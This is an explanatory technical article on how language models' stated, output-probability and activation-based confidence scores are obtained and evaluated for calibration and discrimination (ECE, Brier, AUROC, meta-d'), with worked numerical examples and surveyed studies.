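# Measuring Whether a Language Model's Stated or Internal Confidence Tracks Its Correctness: Calibration, AUROC, Mirror Controls and Random-Direction Baselines

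## How a confidence score is obtained from a language model

A language model's confidence score is a number that estimates how likely one of its answers is to be correct. Wrong answers usually read as smoothly as right ones, so people who rely on the answers want another way to tell them apart. If the score is reliable, a system can decline to answer or pass the question to a person when the score is low.

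Researchers have several ways to get a confidence score from a language model, and these often give different scores for the same answer. The test for each method is roughly the same: researchers collect many questions with known answers, record the model's answer and confidence score for each, mark the answers right or wrong, and check whether the scores track correctness. Scores can do this through calibration, where confidence matches the share of answers that are correct (70% of the answers given 70% confidence are right), or through discrimination, where correct answers score higher than wrong ones.

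### Tokens, logits and activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it computes one number for every token in the vocabulary, the token's logit. A function named softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities for the next token:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the vocabulary has three tokens with logits of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling), appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

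A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, turns text into logits through the residual stream, which consists of a vector at each token position, often with several thousand entries. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer and a rescaling step, the model multiplies the resulting vector $h$ by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of token $i$ is the dot product $z_i = u_i \cdot h$, so a token becomes likely when $h$ points along that token's row.

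Researchers can use the same operation to read activations. They choose a direction, meaning a vector $d$ of length 1, and compute $s = d \cdot h$, the projection of the activation $h$ onto $d$. The projection is large when the activation extends far along $d$, zero when the two are perpendicular, and negative when the activation points the other way. In two dimensions, projecting an activation of (3, 1) onto (0.6, 0.8) gives 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. The calculation gives a number for any direction, whether or not that direction has anything to do with confidence.

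The gap between the logits of "Yes" and "No" equals $(u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}) \cdot h$, which is, up to a scale factor, the projection of $h$ onto $u_{\text{Yes}} - u_{\text{No}}$. Reading confidence from a model's outputs therefore overlaps with reading it from its activations.

### One question, four scores

One prompt in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) includes the trivia question "Who was the third president of the United States?" Suppose the model correctly answers "Thomas Jefferson". Four kinds of confidence score can be obtained for that answer.

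| Score | Where the number comes from | Access it requires | Moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | A number or phrase in the model's reply | Text in, text out | Usually after the answer, in the same reply or a later one |
| Token-probability confidence | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | Output probabilities, or many samples | During the answer, or later by feeding the answer back in |
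| P(True) | Probability of "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is right | Output probabilities, or many samples | After the answer |
| Internal confidence | Projection of an activation, or another readout of it | The model's activations | Before, during or after the answer |

Verbalized confidence, which the model states in its reply, is the easiest to obtain. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, told models to give their best guess and "the probability that it is correct (0.0 to 1.0)", so a reply might consist of "Thomas Jefferson" and 0.95. They also tried asking for the probability in a second round, after the answer, and having the model choose from phrases ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". They used a survey of 123 people to assign a probability to each phrase. One difficulty with verbalized confidence is that the reply may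 not contain a usable number. Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, asked small vision-language models (which take images as well as text) for an answer and a confidence. The parser found a confidence in only 64% of the replies from a 2-billion-parameter model compressed to 4-bit precision.

Token-probability confidence is calculated from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens as it wrote the answer. If "Thomas" had probability 0.80 and "Jefferson" then had 0.98, the probability of the whole string is their product, 0.78. Products shrink as answers get longer because every extra factor is below 1, so Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean, $(\prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t)^{1/T}$, which here gives 0.89. Ferdous takes the ordinary mean and calls it "internal confidence", a confusing label because the number comes from output probabilities,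 not activations. Multiple-choice questions are simpler because the answer is one token. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, read the probabilities of the option numbers immediately after the prefix "Answer:".

Many closed models do not expose these probabilities, so Tian and colleagues drew ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one. With an open model, a researcher can also feed a finished answer back in and read the probability of each token, but must choose what text to put before the answer, a choice that is easy to overlook. Kim and Kang scored the same answers after different text, using five open models and four question sets. The mean score was .149 after the bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. The ranking of the answers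 by score also changed, so no simple rescaling would undo the difference.

A deeper objection is that token probabilities express uncertainty about wording rather than about the claim, as *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) points out. A model could favour Jefferson over every other president and still split its probability among "Jefferson", "Thomas Jefferson" and "It was Thomas Jefferson", leaving each with a modest score. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives the opposite case with "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false statement in which each word is likely given the words before it.

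P(True) avoids the problem that an answer such as "Thomas Jefferson" can be written in many ways, because it uses one short label for "right" and one for "wrong". Kadavath and colleagues gave the model a question and the answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and read the probabilities of the two options. Lin and colleagues used a similar score, the probability of the token "True" appended to the answer. Like a request for stated confidence, P(True) involves prompting the model to judge an answer, but the score comes from the output distribution.

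Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was typically near 50% and poorly calibrated when the prompt contained no worked examples, and that adding examples improved the calibration. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped. Their illustration lists Monroe, Jefferson (twice), Adams and Washington, and then asks about Monroe. They add that a model normally has no explicit way of knowing whether it wrote the proposed answer. P(True) is therefore a judgement about a piece of text, which in these experiments is the model's own.

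A researcher with access to a model's activations can compute an internal confidence score without using its output, by choosing a layer, a token position and a direction, and projecting the activation onto that direction. The position can be the last token of the question, so the score can be computed before the model answers. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the residual stream at the last prompt token in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions that included an option to abstain. They picked 25 correctly answered questions on which the best answer's probability exceeded the abstain option's by a wide margin, and 25 on which the margin was narrow. They then subtracted the narrow group's mean activation from the wide group's to get a vector. Adding this vector to the residual stream to push the model toward high confidence made it abstain less often. The study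 used the vector for this kind of steering, but projecting an activation onto it would give a confidence score.

An internal confidence score depends on how the direction in activation space is chosen. One method trains a probe, a simple classifier, on activations labeled by whether the model's answer was correct. Other methods build the direction from the unembedding rows of words such as "certain" and "unsure", or use the Jacobian lens (J-lens), which translates intermediate activations into scores over vocabulary tokens.

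### Marking the answers

Testing any of these scores requires deciding which answers were correct. Kadavath and colleagues marked their trivia questions by comparing strings. Requiring an exact match would reject "Jefferson" when the reference answer is "Thomas Jefferson". Tian and colleagues found that this rejected too many correct answers, so they asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 whether the answer and the reference meant the same thing. They used GPT-4 for TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, because GPT-3.5's judgments there differed too often from a human evaluator's. Other methods, including ROUGE and BLEU, measure overlap in words or phrases, and the researcher has to pick a threshold above which an answer counts as correct. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) compared these methods on question-answering data and found that the results from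 ROUGE and BLEU differed substantially from each other and from those of a language model acting as judge.

Human marking of answers is rare. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty scores and found that 61 used an automated judge. Only 14 of those 61 checked the judge's marks against human marks.

Marking errors affect every later number, and how much harm they do depends on what they correlate with. Discrimination is usually summarized by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with 0.5 as chance. Suppose the true AUROC is 0.80, but 10% of the answers marked correct are really wrong and 10% of those marked wrong are really correct, with mistakes unrelated to the score. When one answer is drawn at random from each group, both marks are right in 81% of pairs and both are wrong in 1%. In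 the other 18%, the two answers are either both correct or both wrong, so each is equally likely to score higher. The measured AUROC is therefore 0.81 × 0.80 + 0.01 × 0.20 + 0.18 × 0.50, or 0.74.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, describe an AUROC with unrelated errors of this kind as noisy but unbiased, though they acknowledge that it may move toward 0.5. "Unbiased" is fair for comparisons between methods, since the errors favour none of them, but the AUROC value itself is biased. In the example, the estimate would settle at 0.74 with more data, not 0.80.

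It is worse when the marker's mistakes correlate with the confidence score. Santilli and colleagues document this with answer length. The product of token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, and a common version of ROUGE also gives long answers lower marks, even when they are correct. This shared effect of length raises the measured AUROC for a reason unrelated to whether the model knew the answer. They tested eight scoring methods against seven markers, on four datasets and four models. Answer length alone was competitive with methods designed to measure confidence under word-overlap markers, but came last under language-model judges. Santilli and colleagues recommend these judges because they also agreed best with human annotators on a sample of 450 answers. However, they warn that if the same model judges the answers and supplies the confidence score, the judgments and scores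 may share mistakes.

Strict marking affects calibration differently, because it lowers the accuracy that confidence is compared with. When Kim and Kang replaced a lenient rule (either the answer or the reference contains the other) with exact matching, accuracy on the same answers fell from .493 to .387, averaged over 15 combinations of model and dataset. Although the model hasn't changed, confidence scores that were already too high now look more overconfident, and scores that were too low look better calibrated.

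### The early results, and what they left open

The first papers on verbalized confidence and P(True) tested models that are now several generations old, so their figures don't describe current models. Lin and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 to state its confidence on arithmetic, using its success rate on each type of problem as the training label. After training on addition and subtraction, its stated confidence had a lower mean squared error than the answer's token probability on questions with several correct answers (22.0 against 37.4, in percentage terms), but a higher one on multiplication and division (15.5 against 10.4). Kadavath and colleagues tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters and found that self-evaluation through P(True) improved with size on almost every task. A year later, Tian and colleagues reported that ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude could state usable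 confidence scores without being finetuned to do so. For ChatGPT on TriviaQA, the expected calibration error (ECE, a measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy) was 0.068 for stated confidence, against 0.140 for sampled answer probabilities and 0.164 for P(True). But Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence stated by GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2 mostly fell between 80% and 100%, in multiples of 5, and that even GPT-4 averaged an AUROC of only 62.7%.

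Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict, from a question alone, the probability that the model would answer it correctly. They called this probability P(IK), for "I know". To make the training labels, they sampled 30 answers to each question and counted the correct ones. They then finetuned the whole model together with an added output, and read the score from that output at the last token of the question. On unseen trivia questions, the score was well calibrated and distinguished questions the model could answer from those it could not.

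A footnote raises the possibility that the model had learned how hard a question is in general, rather than whether it knew the answer itself. Either would predict correctness. Most models can name the third president, so a score based only on how well known a fact is would be high on that question and would appear accurate. Kadavath and colleagues addressed this in part by comparing two models of roughly equal ability with different training data. The models were somewhat better at predicting their own successes than each other's, which is evidence that the predictions reflect something specific to each model, although general difficulty could still explain much of their accuracy.

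A confidence score may depend on the difficulty of the question, the length of the answer, the wording of the prompt, or a preference for the token "True" regardless of the proposed answer. So even when a score predicts correctness, it may still be unclear what the researcher has measured.

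## Calibration, discrimination and AUROC

Suppose a language model answers ten questions and states a confidence for each answer. Six answers are correct, with confidences of 95%, 95%, 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%. The four wrong answers have confidences of 95%, 90%, 90% and 80%. The average confidence is 90% and the accuracy is 60%, so the model is overconfident by 30 percentage points. Its confidence still carries some information about correctness, because three of the four answers at 95% are correct, compared with half of those at 90% and half of those at 80%. Calibration metrics detect the overconfidence, and discrimination metrics measure how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. Ten answers are far too few to evaluate a real model, but readers can check every number in this example by hand.

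### Calibration and ECE

In symbols, perfect calibration means that

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

Nobody can check this directly for a continuous score, because hardly any two answers have exactly the same confidence. Researchers therefore sort the $n$ answers into $M$ bins of similar confidence and compare the accuracy in each bin $B_m$ with its mean confidence. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in the bin:

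$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The ten answers have only three distinct confidences, so each one can be its own bin.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 3 | 75% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4 | 2 | 50% | 0.40 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.30 |

The ECE is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.30. The largest single gap, 0.40, is the maximum calibration error, which matters more when one badly misleading confidence level could do serious harm. A reliability diagram plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. Perfect calibration puts every point on the diagonal, and here all three points lie below it. The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a large gap may come from only a few answers.

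These tools were already standard before language models became popular. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used them to compare an old five-layer image classifier with a 110-layer one. The old network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the deeper network was more accurate but substantially overconfident. Guo and colleagues suggested that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by becoming more confident. In one training run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the network's probabilities on the test images were getting worse.

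They also found that a simple correction, temperature scaling, usually worked well. It divides all the logits by one constant, which the researcher chooses on held-out data. This makes the probabilities less extreme (or more extreme, if the constant is below 1) without changing which option is most probable, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. This kind of miscalibration is therefore easy to correct, at least on questions similar to the held-out ones.

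The same is true of the ten answers. Subtracting 30 points from every confidence gives 65%, 60% and 50%, which differ from the accuracies by 0.10, 0.10 and 0. The ECE drops from 0.30 to 0.08, even though the subtraction adds no information about which answers are wrong.

However, the 0.08 depends on the choice of bins. With two bins, one for scores up to 50% and one for scores above, the upper bin contains eight answers with a mean confidence of 62.5%, and five of them (62.5%) are correct. The lower bin's mean confidence also matches its accuracy, so the ECE is 0. The scores at 65% were too low and those at 60% too high, but the two errors cancel in the wide bin. Very narrow bins inflate the ECE instead. If the scores differ slightly and each answer falls in its own bin, every bin has an accuracy of 0 or 1, and the ECE rises to about 0.47. An ECE is hard to interpret without the number of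 bins, the number of answers, and whether the bins have equal widths or hold equal numbers of answers.

### The Brier score

The Brier score avoids bins by taking the mean squared difference between each confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. A correct answer at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the sum of squared errors, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. The ten original answers have a score of 0.323.

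Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, a review of how psychologists measure people's knowledge of their own performance, describe a way to split this score into three parts. If group $k$ contains $n_k$ answers with the same confidence $c_k$ and accuracy $a_k$, and the overall accuracy is $\bar a$, then

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(c_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - \bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

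Reliability is a squared version of the calibration gap, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures how far the groups' accuracies spread around the overall accuracy, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on how often the model is right, and is largest at 50% accuracy. The split is exact when every answer in a group has the same confidence; otherwise, the three terms don't account for all of the score.

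For the ten answers, reliability is 0.098, resolution is 0.015 and uncertainty is 0.24, which gives a Brier score of 0.098 − 0.015 + 0.24 = 0.323. Subtracting 30 points from each confidence level removes most of the miscalibration, lowering reliability to 0.008 and the Brier score to 0.233. The other two terms don't change. Resolution is small, and changing the values assigned to the three confidence levels cannot increase it.

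### AUROC

To calculate AUROC, compare every correct answer with every wrong one. With $n_+$ correct answers, $n_-$ wrong ones and scores $s$,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{correct}}\;\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{wrong}} \Bigl(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\Bigr)$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Six correct and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. Each correct answer at 95% ties with one wrong answer and beats three, for 3.5 points. Each correct answer at 90% loses to one, ties with two and beats one, for 2 points. The correct answer at 80% loses to three and ties with one, for half a point. The total is 3 × 3.5 + 2 × 2 + 0.5 = 15, and the AUROC is 15/24 = 0.625.

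The name "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve" comes from another way to calculate the same number, in which we accept every answer whose confidence is at or above a threshold. At a threshold of 95%, we accept 3 of the 6 correct answers and 1 of the 4 wrong ones. At 90%, we accept 5 of the correct answers and 3 of the wrong ones, and at 80% we accept everything. If we plot the accepted share of correct answers against the accepted share of wrong ones and join the points with straight lines, the area under the curve is 0.625.

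AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so strictly increasing transformations, such as subtracting 30 points, taking logarithms or multiplying by 1,000, leave it unchanged. That makes it convenient for internal confidence, because a projection isn't naturally a probability. To convert a projection $s$ into a probability, a researcher can fit $\sigma(as + b)$ to held-out answers, where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This is called Platt scaling, and it can greatly improve calibration but does not affect AUROC if $a$ is positive. Temperature scaling can change AUROC slightly when there are more than two options, because the top option's new probability depends on all the other logits, so a few answers may change order.

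AUROC also does not depend on the share of answers that are correct. Adding a second copy of each wrong answer to the example lowers accuracy from 60% to 43% but leaves the AUROC at 0.625.

A good score on one metric doesn't imply a good score on the other. If the model gives 60% to all ten answers and six are correct, its ECE is 0, but every pair is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which confidence is 100% for every correct response and 99% for every wrong one. The AUROC is then 1, but the wrong responses are badly calibrated.

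| Confidence on the ten answers | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated | 0.30 | 0.323 | 0.625 |
| 30 points lower | 0.08 | 0.233 | 0.625 |
| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.5 |
| 100% if correct, 99% if wrong | 0.40 | 0.392 | 1.0 |

The constant 60% has the best ECE of the four. The scores lowered by 30 points have the best Brier score by a narrow margin, because the Brier score also improves with resolution. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that reporting the true probability minimizes it on average. ECE isn't one, since a constant equal to the overall accuracy also minimizes it. But the Brier score can also mislead, as it ranks the perfect separation in the last row below a constant.

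One confidence score can have a better ECE than another and still be worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé) compared six ways of getting a confidence score from Qwen3-32B, an open model, on four text classification datasets. Random numbers had an average ECE of 0.223, better than five of the six methods, including stated confidence at 0.235. But the random numbers' AUROC was 0.482, compared with 0.661 for stated confidence.

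### Stating a risk or choosing what to defer

Confidence must be calibrated if someone will read it as a probability. A doctor who sees "90%" and is willing to accept one error in ten needs about nine in ten of the answers marked "90%" to be correct. A fixed rule such as "answer only if confidence is at least 80%" also requires calibration. In the example, this rule would let through all ten answers, four of them wrong.

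When the score is only used to choose which answers a person checks, its ranking of the answers matters more than its calibration. If reviewers have time to check 20% of the answers, the system can send them the 20% with the lowest scores, whatever those scores are. AUROC summarizes the ranking over all thresholds. A risk-coverage curve shows the result at each threshold, so it is more useful to the person who has to pick one. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers itself, and risk is the error rate among those answers. In the example, risk is 40% at full coverage, 37.5% after deferring the answers scored at 80%, and 25% after also deferring those scored at 90%.

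The error rate on the answers a deferral system accepts depends on the model's overall accuracy as well as its AUROC, so a higher AUROC does not always mean a better system. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, ranked four open models' answers to trivia questions by average token log-probability and kept the top half. Llama-3-8B-Base had an AUROC of 0.847, and its accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%. Gemma-2-9B-Instruct had a lower AUROC, 0.760, and its accuracy rose less, from 62.7% to 80.1%, but its accepted answers were still more accurate than Llama's. AUROC is therefore suitable for measuring how much a confidence score adds to a given model, but not for choosing between models.

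### Few distinct values and many ties

Newer models still tend to state their confidence in round numbers, as Xiong and colleagues found with earlier ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave only eight different confidence values on SST-2, a dataset of sentences from film reviews marked positive or negative, and that more than half of its responses gave exactly 95%. The pattern was similar with reasoning on or off, and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Cacioli, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that more than 78% of responses on a 0–100 scale fell on three round numbers.

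Ties affect both AUROC and how a system can use the score. In the ten-answer example, 8 of the 24 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half gives 0.625, while counting them all as losses gives 0.46 and as wins gives 0.79. Half is a sensible convention because it gives the average result of breaking ties at random, but software that sorts the answers and breaks ties by their position in the file can produce a result anywhere from 0.46 to 0.79.

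Ties also leave few thresholds to choose from. For Qwen3-32B on SST-2, deferring 23.6% of the predictions gave 97.9% accuracy on the rest. The next available threshold deferred 39.7%, so getting above 98% meant deferring another 16% of the predictions.

Merdjanovska and colleagues show that ties can even reverse the ranking of methods. They looked at AUARC, the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of predictions the system rejects. By convention, accuracy is 1 when the system rejects everything. If a score has few distinct values, the curve has few points, and the researcher has to decide how to fill the gaps. A researcher who joins the points with straight lines assumes that accuracy improves gradually between them, although no thresholds exist there. A stepwise curve holds accuracy at its last value until the next threshold.

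The ten answers show that joining the points with straight lines can mislead. The stated confidences give points at rejection rates of 0, 20%, 60% and 100%, with accuracies of 0.60, 0.625, 0.75 and 1. The area under the curve is about 0.75 with straight lines and 0.67 with steps. A constant confidence of 60% gives only the two end points. Its area is 0.60 with steps, but 0.80 with a straight line, which beats the stated confidences even though a constant can't separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Merdjanovska and colleagues found the same problem with consistency sampling, which draws four responses and uses the frequency of the predicted class as the confidence. Its average AUARC was the best of five methods with straight lines (0.808) and the worst with steps (0.683). Token probabilities, which had almost no ties, scored 0.723 either way.

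Their remedy is to average over the digits the model could have written, weighted by their probabilities. If a model writes "95" but gave the first digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, the score is 92. The method approximates by treating the two digits as independent. On SST-2, it produced 630 distinct values instead of 8, and the system only had to reject 28.1% of predictions to reach 98% accuracy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.661 to 0.670. The extra values mostly make the score easier to use and add little information beyond the round numbers.

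A confidence score with only two values can still have a respectable AUROC. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tested Gemma 3 4B, which stated near-maximum confidence on 97.7% of trivia questions and had an AUROC of 0.554. After an exploratory round of finetuning, the model almost always stated either 5% or 95%, and its AUROC was 0.774. Answers given 95% confidence were correct 77.1% of the time and those given 5% were correct 22.3% of the time, so stated confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well but was far too extreme as a probability. The model's accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%.

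### Comparing AUROCs

Two confidence scores for the same set of answers can be compared directly, since the correct and wrong answers are the same for both. Comparing two models is harder, because the models get different questions right.

A model's AUROC can rise or fall when it becomes more accurate, even if its stated confidences stay the same. Suppose a second model states the same ten confidences but answers one more question correctly. If that question is the wrong answer at 80%, the AUROC falls from 0.625 to 0.45. If it is the wrong answer at 95%, the AUROC rises to 0.79. With thousands of questions, a single answer has little effect, but a more accurate model differs on many of them, and its remaining mistakes may be unusually easy or hard to detect.

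Marking errors can distort the comparison further. Cacioli found that the automatic marker in earlier versions of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* had marked 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's as wrong, because it often rejected a correct name inside a longer sentence. With more accurate marking, Mistral-7B-Instruct's AUROC dropped from 0.855 to 0.792, and it fell from first to third of the four models.

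Pooling datasets can also make AUROC misleading. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to every answer on an easy dataset, where 90 of 100 answers are correct, and 60% to every answer on a hard one, where 30 of 100 are correct. Within each dataset all the scores are equal, so the AUROC is 0.5. Pooling the datasets raises it to 0.81 because the scores differ between datasets, and most correct answers come from the easy one and most wrong answers from the hard one.

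The same thing can happen within one dataset if its questions vary in difficulty. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions with difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1 and ten answers to each. They tested a score that gave all ten answers the same value, the chance of answering that question correctly, so it could not separate right answers from wrong ones to the same question. It still had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. Comparing only answers to the same question would have shown this limitation, because all those pairs are tied.

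*How experimental procedures influence estimates of metacognitive ability* (Rahnev and Fleming, 2019) reanalyzed experiments on human visual perception and found that AUROCs were higher when the procedure kept adjusting the difficulty than when the difficulty was fixed.

Pooled AUROC is appropriate for a system that decides which questions to defer, because recognizing hard questions helps it decide, and the score describes its performance on that mix of questions. But pooled AUROC is poor evidence that a model can assess its own answers. To test that, it is better to calculate AUROC within each dataset, and within narrow bands of difficulty if possible. A similar adjustment applies to answer length.

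AUROC can also fall below 0.5, meaning that wrong answers tend to score higher than correct ones. The cause is often the sign of the score. Entropy, for example, is high when a model is uncertain, so it must be negated to serve as a confidence score. Negating a score turns an AUROC of $A$ into $1 - A$, so 0.375 becomes 0.625. An AUROC slightly below 0.5 may also be due to chance, like the 0.482 for random numbers, and such deviations tend to be larger when there are fewer answers. The sign should come from the definition of the score or from separate data, because negating a score whenever its AUROC falls below 0.5 guarantees a result of at least 0.5 even for pure noise.

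### Separating confidence from task accuracy

Psychologists have worked for decades on how to compare confidence between people who differ in ability, mostly using signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes a Type-1 decision, which is about the world (such as whether a film review is positive or negative), from a Type-2 decision, which is about whether the Type-1 decision was correct. An AUROC for confidence against correctness is therefore a Type-2 AUROC, which some papers write as AUROC₂ or AUC2.

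The standard model applies to tasks with two possible answers, S1 and S2. Each item produces some amount of internal evidence $x$, which follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The distribution for S2 items lies further to the right than the one for S1 items, and the distance between their means is the sensitivity, $d'$ ("d-prime"). The observer responds "S2" if $x$ is above a criterion, and "S1" if it is below. Sensitivity can be calculated from the hit rate (the share of S2 items that get the response "S2") and the false-alarm rate (the share of S1 items that get it):

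$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% give a $d'$ of about 2.

An ideal observer's confidence depends on how far $x$ is from the criterion. Even for this observer, AUROC increases with $d'$. With the criterion halfway between the two means, a $d'$ of 1 gives 69% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.66, while a $d'$ of 2 gives 84% accuracy and an AUROC of about 0.80. Both observers use all their evidence, but the second has better evidence. At a $d'$ of 0, every correct answer is a lucky guess, so no confidence score based on the same evidence can separate correct answers from wrong ones better than chance.

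Meta-$d'$ uses this relationship in reverse. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that the researcher actually observed. If a model has a $d'$ of 2 but its confidence only separates right from wrong as well as an ideal observer's would at a $d'$ of 1, its meta-$d'$ is 1. The ratio

$$M_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

is then 0.5, which means that half of the available sensitivity reached the confidence ratings. A ratio above 1 is possible if the observer gets more information after answering.

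Servajean and Servajean applied this to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task. The ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90. AUROC mostly followed $d'$ across tasks and models, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the ratio did not, which suggests that only task difficulty changed and the models' confidence stayed about equally efficient. In one comparison, Mistral on speech versus writing had a higher ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on sentiment.

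The ratio is only a partial solution. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on data from people doing two-choice tasks. From the hardest to the easiest conditions, AUROC and meta-$d'$ both rose by more than two standard deviations, while the ratio fell by 0.18. Rahnev concludes that no measure is perfect, and recommends at least 100 trials per person for studies of individual differences. Rahnev and Fleming found that mixing difficulty levels inflates the ratio too, so pooling easy and hard items is still unsafe.

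A simpler measure, Type-2 $d'$, applies the formula for $d'$ to confidence, counting high confidence in a correct answer as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to measure whether models know which questions they can answer. Fleming and Lau advise against it. The formula assumes that the evidence for correct and wrong answers is normally distributed with equal variances, which cannot be true if the evidence for S1 and S2 is distributed that way. As a result, Type-2 $d'$ can change when an observer merely becomes more willing to report high confidence.

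A more basic limitation of meta-$d'$ for language models is that most questions don't have just two possible answers. "Who was the third president of the United States?" has no S1 and S2, so there is no ordinary $d'$ to divide by. As a workaround, Cacioli treated "correct" and "wrong" as the two categories in an earlier version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, but later withdrew this method because $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then come from the same table of confidence and correctness, which makes their ratio close to 1 by construction.

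The replacement is an information measure. It divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness (how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about correctness) by the total uncertainty about correctness:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\ \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

For the ten answers at the start, this is about 0.05, so the stated confidence removes roughly 5% of the uncertainty. Small samples inflate the figure, and Cacioli corrects for this by shuffling the confidences among the answers many times and subtracting the average result. The four models scored between 0.151 and 0.300 on trivia questions. The measure works for any type of question, but it lacks the main attraction of meta-$d'$, which is a comparison with an ideal observer that has the same knowledge. In these experiments it ranked the models in the same order as AUROC.

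## What stated confidence responds to besides correctness

In experiments from 2025 and 2026, a language model's stated confidence in an answer such as "Thomas Jefferson" often changed a lot depending on who typed the name, which accepted spelling appeared, or whether the rating scale ended at 20 or at 100. In some cases, it changed by more than the difference in confidence between a right answer and a wrong one. These details don't affect the chance that the answer is right, so if stated confidence estimated only that chance, it should stay about the same when they change.

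### The wording and source of the answer

Kim and Kang tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on trivia, science, common misconceptions and exam questions. They wrote an answer into the model's reply and let the model fill in only the probability. Sometimes they supplied the dataset's reference answer and sometimes a wrong answer another model had given to the same question.

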